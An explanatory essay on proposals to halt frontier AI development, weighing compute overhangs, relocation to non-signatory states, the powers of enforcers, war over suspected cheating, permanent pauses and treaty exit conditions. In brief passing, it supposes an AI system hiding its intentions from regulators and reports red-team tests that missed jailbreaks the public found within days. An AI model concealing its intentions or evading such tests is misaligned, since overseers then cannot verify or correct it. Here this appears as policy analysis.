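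If computing power doubles every six months, a five-year pause contains ten doublings, and

2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Developers would therefore restart with about 1,000 times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. Without the pause, they would have gained it gradually, with six months to study the effects of each doubling. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, after five years each operation would be worth 243 times as much, for a combined increase of almost 250,000-fold.

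*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals people did not intend, comes from sudden jumps like this. Such jumps leave people much less time to evaluate a system, work out how to improve it and intervene.

The hardwired pause would avoid most of the overhang. The number of chips that can train frontier models would stop growing and then fall as governments retired the old ones. After the pause, manufacturers would have to build new training chips, which would spread the growth over years. Algorithms could still improve, but if a research ban cut their progress to a tenth of its usual rate, they would become only about 1.7 times as efficient in five years.

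A thousandfold overhang is also a high estimate for a strict halt, because companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht says there is little overhang today because researchers have made each breakthrough about as soon as chips were powerful enough for it. He considers this lucky and thinks a pause would end it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, by a supporter of a pause, replies that the overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI takes over research from people. But automated researchers would presumably go faster still with 1,000 times as many chips.

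It would be better to end the halt in steps. If the legal limit on computing power doubled every three months, developers would need two and a half years to reach ten doublings. But this works only while someone can enforce the limit. If the agreement collapses, developers could use all the extra computing power at once.

Plan A is the most exposed to this danger because it calls for building data centres during the agreement. As a safeguard, *A short summary of AI 2040* would have China put its new data centres in Canada and the United States put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, thinks the building programme is wise only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both verification and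 the destruction of chips are reliable.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that anyone could destroy a defector's chips in time, when a delay of days could be fatal. The defector might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms or have troops ready to defend the sites. It could also copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere just before losing its data centres. Millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could help it find weaknesses in the scheme. Destroying most of the chips would not be enough either, because after a thousandfold build-up, a country that saved 1% of its chips would still have ten times what it had before the deal.

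### A lead for less careful developers

Leicht's main objection is that a halt may move AI development instead of stopping it. If only the United States pauses, chips, money and researchers will gradually gather in countries where the work is legal, some of which may be dictatorships. This could also happen under a treaty, because a single state that refuses to join could attract everyone who wants to continue.

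Leicht thinks American politics makes a one-sided halt more likely. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres. Its potential supporters worry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies as well as catastrophe. Leicht expects such a coalition to pass the popular domestic part of a halt before an election and leave the treaty for later.

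*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* predicts that national security officials would resist a one-sided pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. In the discussion below that reply, Leicht answered that this would require officials strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years but too weak to kill it. He is right that both conditions are unlikely to hold together. The bill itself offers some protection by banning exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards, but the ban would not affect chips already abroad.

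The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shows how long a shortage of chips might hold a rival back. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader's performance in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. This progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems doing research could speed it up again.

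This danger is greatest under a national moratorium. The three international designs reduce it by including China, but they still have to deal with countries that stay out. Plan A also deliberately gives up much of the American lead by requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

### Safety research without new models

Researchers mainly learn how AI fails by testing it. If developers stop building stronger models, researchers may run out of useful things to learn from existing ones before seeing the most serious failures. The halt would then use up years without making the next system much safer.

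This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023 because, as Amodei argues, today's models misbehave in enough ways to be worth studying. Limits on publishing weights could still exclude researchers outside the big companies. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks restricting open models would "significantly slow progress in alignment".

Carlsmith thinks the best use of the extra time is to have AI do safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A halt that keeps AI below the level needed for that work would have to last much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use a halt to make people more intelligent so they could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the biology and create the enhanced people, who would still think at human speed. Running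 a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer would remove that speed limit, but he thinks the technology is still far away. By one estimate, fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

MIRI's treaty is the most likely to hold back safety research, because it stops AI earliest and limits training most tightly. The hardwired pause allows declared research in its preserves. Plan A gives researchers the strongest models, but somebody has to build those models first and keep them under control.

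### The power of the enforcers

In 2023 Barnett argued that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with the powers of a police state. The price of computation has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. He compared countries that defied the ban to tax havens, which persist because each one profits from rejecting rules that other countries follow.

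Even a much weaker authority could abuse its powers. It could search a political opponent's computers, shut down a competitor, or ban dangerous AI for everyone else while keeping it for itself. Carlsmith's most important worry about restraint is this concentration of power. A national aviation regulator can ground aircraft without building any, but no comparable neutral body has authority over both the United States and China. The two countries might instead merge their AI work into one huge project, or one of them might gain military supremacy and impose the limits on everyone else.

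Plan A tries to avoid this. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so there would be no single global regulator. They expect verification hardware to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new large data centre. They estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare, so inspectors could leave homes and small offices alone. But 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch AI counted is about 200,000 chips, more than OpenAI probably used to train Astra. They would be scattered among many owners, which would make a huge secret training run difficult, but a limit as low as MIRI's would require inspectors to look for them.

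MIRI's treaty needs the most intrusive surveillance, partly because it also restricts research. MAGIC, the proposed single laboratory for advanced AI, would concentrate the most power in one place. Under the hardwired pause, officials would watch factories and large stocks of chips, which threatens ordinary people much less.

Unrestrained development could also give a company or government overwhelming power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards would help against a corrupt inspector but would do little against a superpower that had already gained military supremacy.

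### War over suspected cheating

MIRI's treaty would allow military force as a last resort against a violator, but governments will sometimes suspect a country that is complying. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating in any year, and inspectors raise an alarm in 80% of the years when it cheats and 10% of the years when it doesn't. Inspectors would then raise a true alarm in 4% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms would be false.

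Governments have gone to war on mistaken evidence, as when the United States led the 2003 invasion of Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Fear can also make extreme measures look reasonable. Barnett recalls that Bertrand Russell, a pacifist during the First World War, argued in the late 1940s for threatening Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government, though he later changed his mind.

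Under a sensible treaty, governments would respond to an alarm with an inspection, and would use force only if a country refused the inspection and other evidence pointed to a dangerous project. This process takes time, and governments will have less of it as the response window shrinks.

War is also possible without a halt, because a country losing the race might attack its rival's data centres before the rival becomes unbeatable. Some strategists hope this threat alone will restrain everyone. Carlsmith thinks such a balance looks dangerously unstable, since it would last only until one side learned to defend itself.

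Plan A uses force against chips instead of cities, but sending troops to seize Chinese property in Canada could easily start a wider conflict. The hardwired pause relies mainly on the loss of future cooperation, so it is less likely to lead to war but also protects less against a government determined to win.

### A pause that never ends

Barnett also warned that a temporary pause could become permanent. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA, but a 1958 suspension of above-ground nuclear tests led to the test ban treaty of 1963. Many countries have banned human cloning indefinitely. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out.

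He describes how this could happen with AI. Regulators would demand proof that a new system was safe, but nobody could give it, because the system might be hiding its intentions. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, and restarting would look more dangerous every year. People who feared for their jobs would defend the ban even if the original danger had passed.

The AI Futures Project has the opposite fear, that even a well-run version of Plan S, its longer and stricter shutdown, could plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race. It points out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. Barnett's claim that a long ban needs a police state supports this view, because most governments would probably abandon the ban before becoming one. Still, a halt could do both kinds of damage if it lasted longer than it was useful and then collapsed without preparation.

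MIRI's treaty is the most likely to become permanent, because it has no end date and sets a demanding standard for resuming. Plan A and the hardwired pause have intended lengths, but they could also last longer than planned, as the German moratorium did.

### How a halt would end

Some advocates would leave the question of how a halt would end until later. *What happens after we stop AI* compares the situation to a burning house, whose owner should put out the fire before deciding whether to keep living there. But unlike putting out a house fire, a halt requires rivals to agree. A government deciding whether to join will want to know how it could get out, and Carlsmith expects proposals with no plan for approving further development to win less support.

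Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental agreements as possible models. None of them includes a test for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most only provide a way for an unhappy member to leave. He then considered how NATO's members and China might relax a cap on training compute, assuming they could not switch off each other's chips.

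He wants an exit condition to have four properties:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should be met only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and other groups may try to block it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A government that changes its mind about AI should have a lawful way out, or it may cheat.
- **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
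- **Precedent.** Governments are more likely to trust a method that has worked in earlier treaties.

He suggests ranking them in that order. The table gives his grades for the main candidates.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
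| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date is simple, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its final years preparing to race. A period without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because weaker systems may behave well when stronger ones would not. If the halt ended only after such a period, someone who wanted it to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

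Progress in safety is a better test, but people have to agree on what counts. Developers might present a safety case based on mathematical proofs, a full explanation of how the model produces its answers, or tests in which people try to make it misbehave. Finke gives an example of how this last kind of test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

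A safety case may also contain the developer's most valuable secrets. A national regulator can keep them from competitors, but Carlsmith points out that the United States would assume that anything it submitted to an international body with Chinese staff would reach China, where it could speed up a secret project. Sharing everything would make secrecy unnecessary, but the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms.

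Governments could instead rely on scientific judgment. A council of experts might estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would kill everyone within 25 years, or decide whether researchers had solved an agreed list of problems. But governments may accept more risk than the experts would, or care more about unemployment than extinction, and they may not want to give a council the final word.

Finke therefore recommends setting the exact conditions later, by a deadline. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest data-centre construction so far has taken. Finke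 includes that right mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

Who could block the end of a halt depends on the voting rule and on what happens if nobody agrees. Under general treaty law, a treaty with no exit clause normally ends only when every member consents. An agreement between NATO's 32 members and China would have 33 parties. If each had an independent 2% chance of refusing to end the halt, there would be a 49% chance that at least one kept it in force. If the halt could end only once a particular country joined a global AI project, that country would also have a veto.

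Under Finke's proposal, if every member has to approve the conditions and any extension, a government that wants to race can reject them all and wait for the agreement to expire. The race would then resume with all the chips built during the halt, because the cap he considers limits training but not chip production. He suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions, which would make deadlock less likely. It would also help for members to agree at the start to raise the cap in steps if the treaty lapses.

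### Whether to build the brakes anyway

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, accepts that most of these dangers are real and still wants governments to build the ability to halt AI development. He starts with an ideal case where every developer obeys, leaders start and end the halt sensibly, and the only downside is delay. During the delay, civilisation would still face other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and he puts the chance that one of them causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. On that estimate, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

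He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years but perhaps not for decades. For the same reason, he criticises advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before restarting. If the risk of some other catastrophe is 0.1% a year, waiting 50 years for a proof would mean about a 5% chance of one.

Real restraint falls well short of this ideal. Leaders may never agree to it, hidden work on algorithms is hard to detect, and safety cases may expose secrets. Restraint could also concentrate power, help authoritarian governments catch up or create an overhang. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He thinks a large international coalition that controlled chips could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable years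 for safety research. He prefers checks before each new level of AI to one long pause.

He would still build the ability to halt because some futures may require it. If people rule out restraint, he writes, in those futures "our plan is to die". Leicht would instead begin with transparency rules, add independent audits, and then pass narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits found. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what would happen if an audit found a system too dangerous to build. Without some way to stop everyone, the auditors could only report the danger.

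Barnett's warning is the strongest challenge to Carlsmith, because people who build a mechanism for halting AI do not control who uses it later. A coalition that asks for a short pause may get an indefinite one. In 2023 Barnett preferred compulsory liability insurance and licences for powerful systems. He accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he saw no firm evidence that one was imminent, partly because GPT-4 seemed to follow human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that reassurance, but they do not affect his political argument, which concerns how governments behave.

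Barnett and Carlsmith disagree less about long bans than this suggests. Carlsmith also doubts that a halt could last for decades, and he admits that the dangers of a particular halt could outweigh its benefits even while a serious risk from AI remained. An agreement that expires unless its members renew it would address Barnett's objection better than a promise to use the power carefully. But it would also make the race more likely to resume before the safety work is finished.
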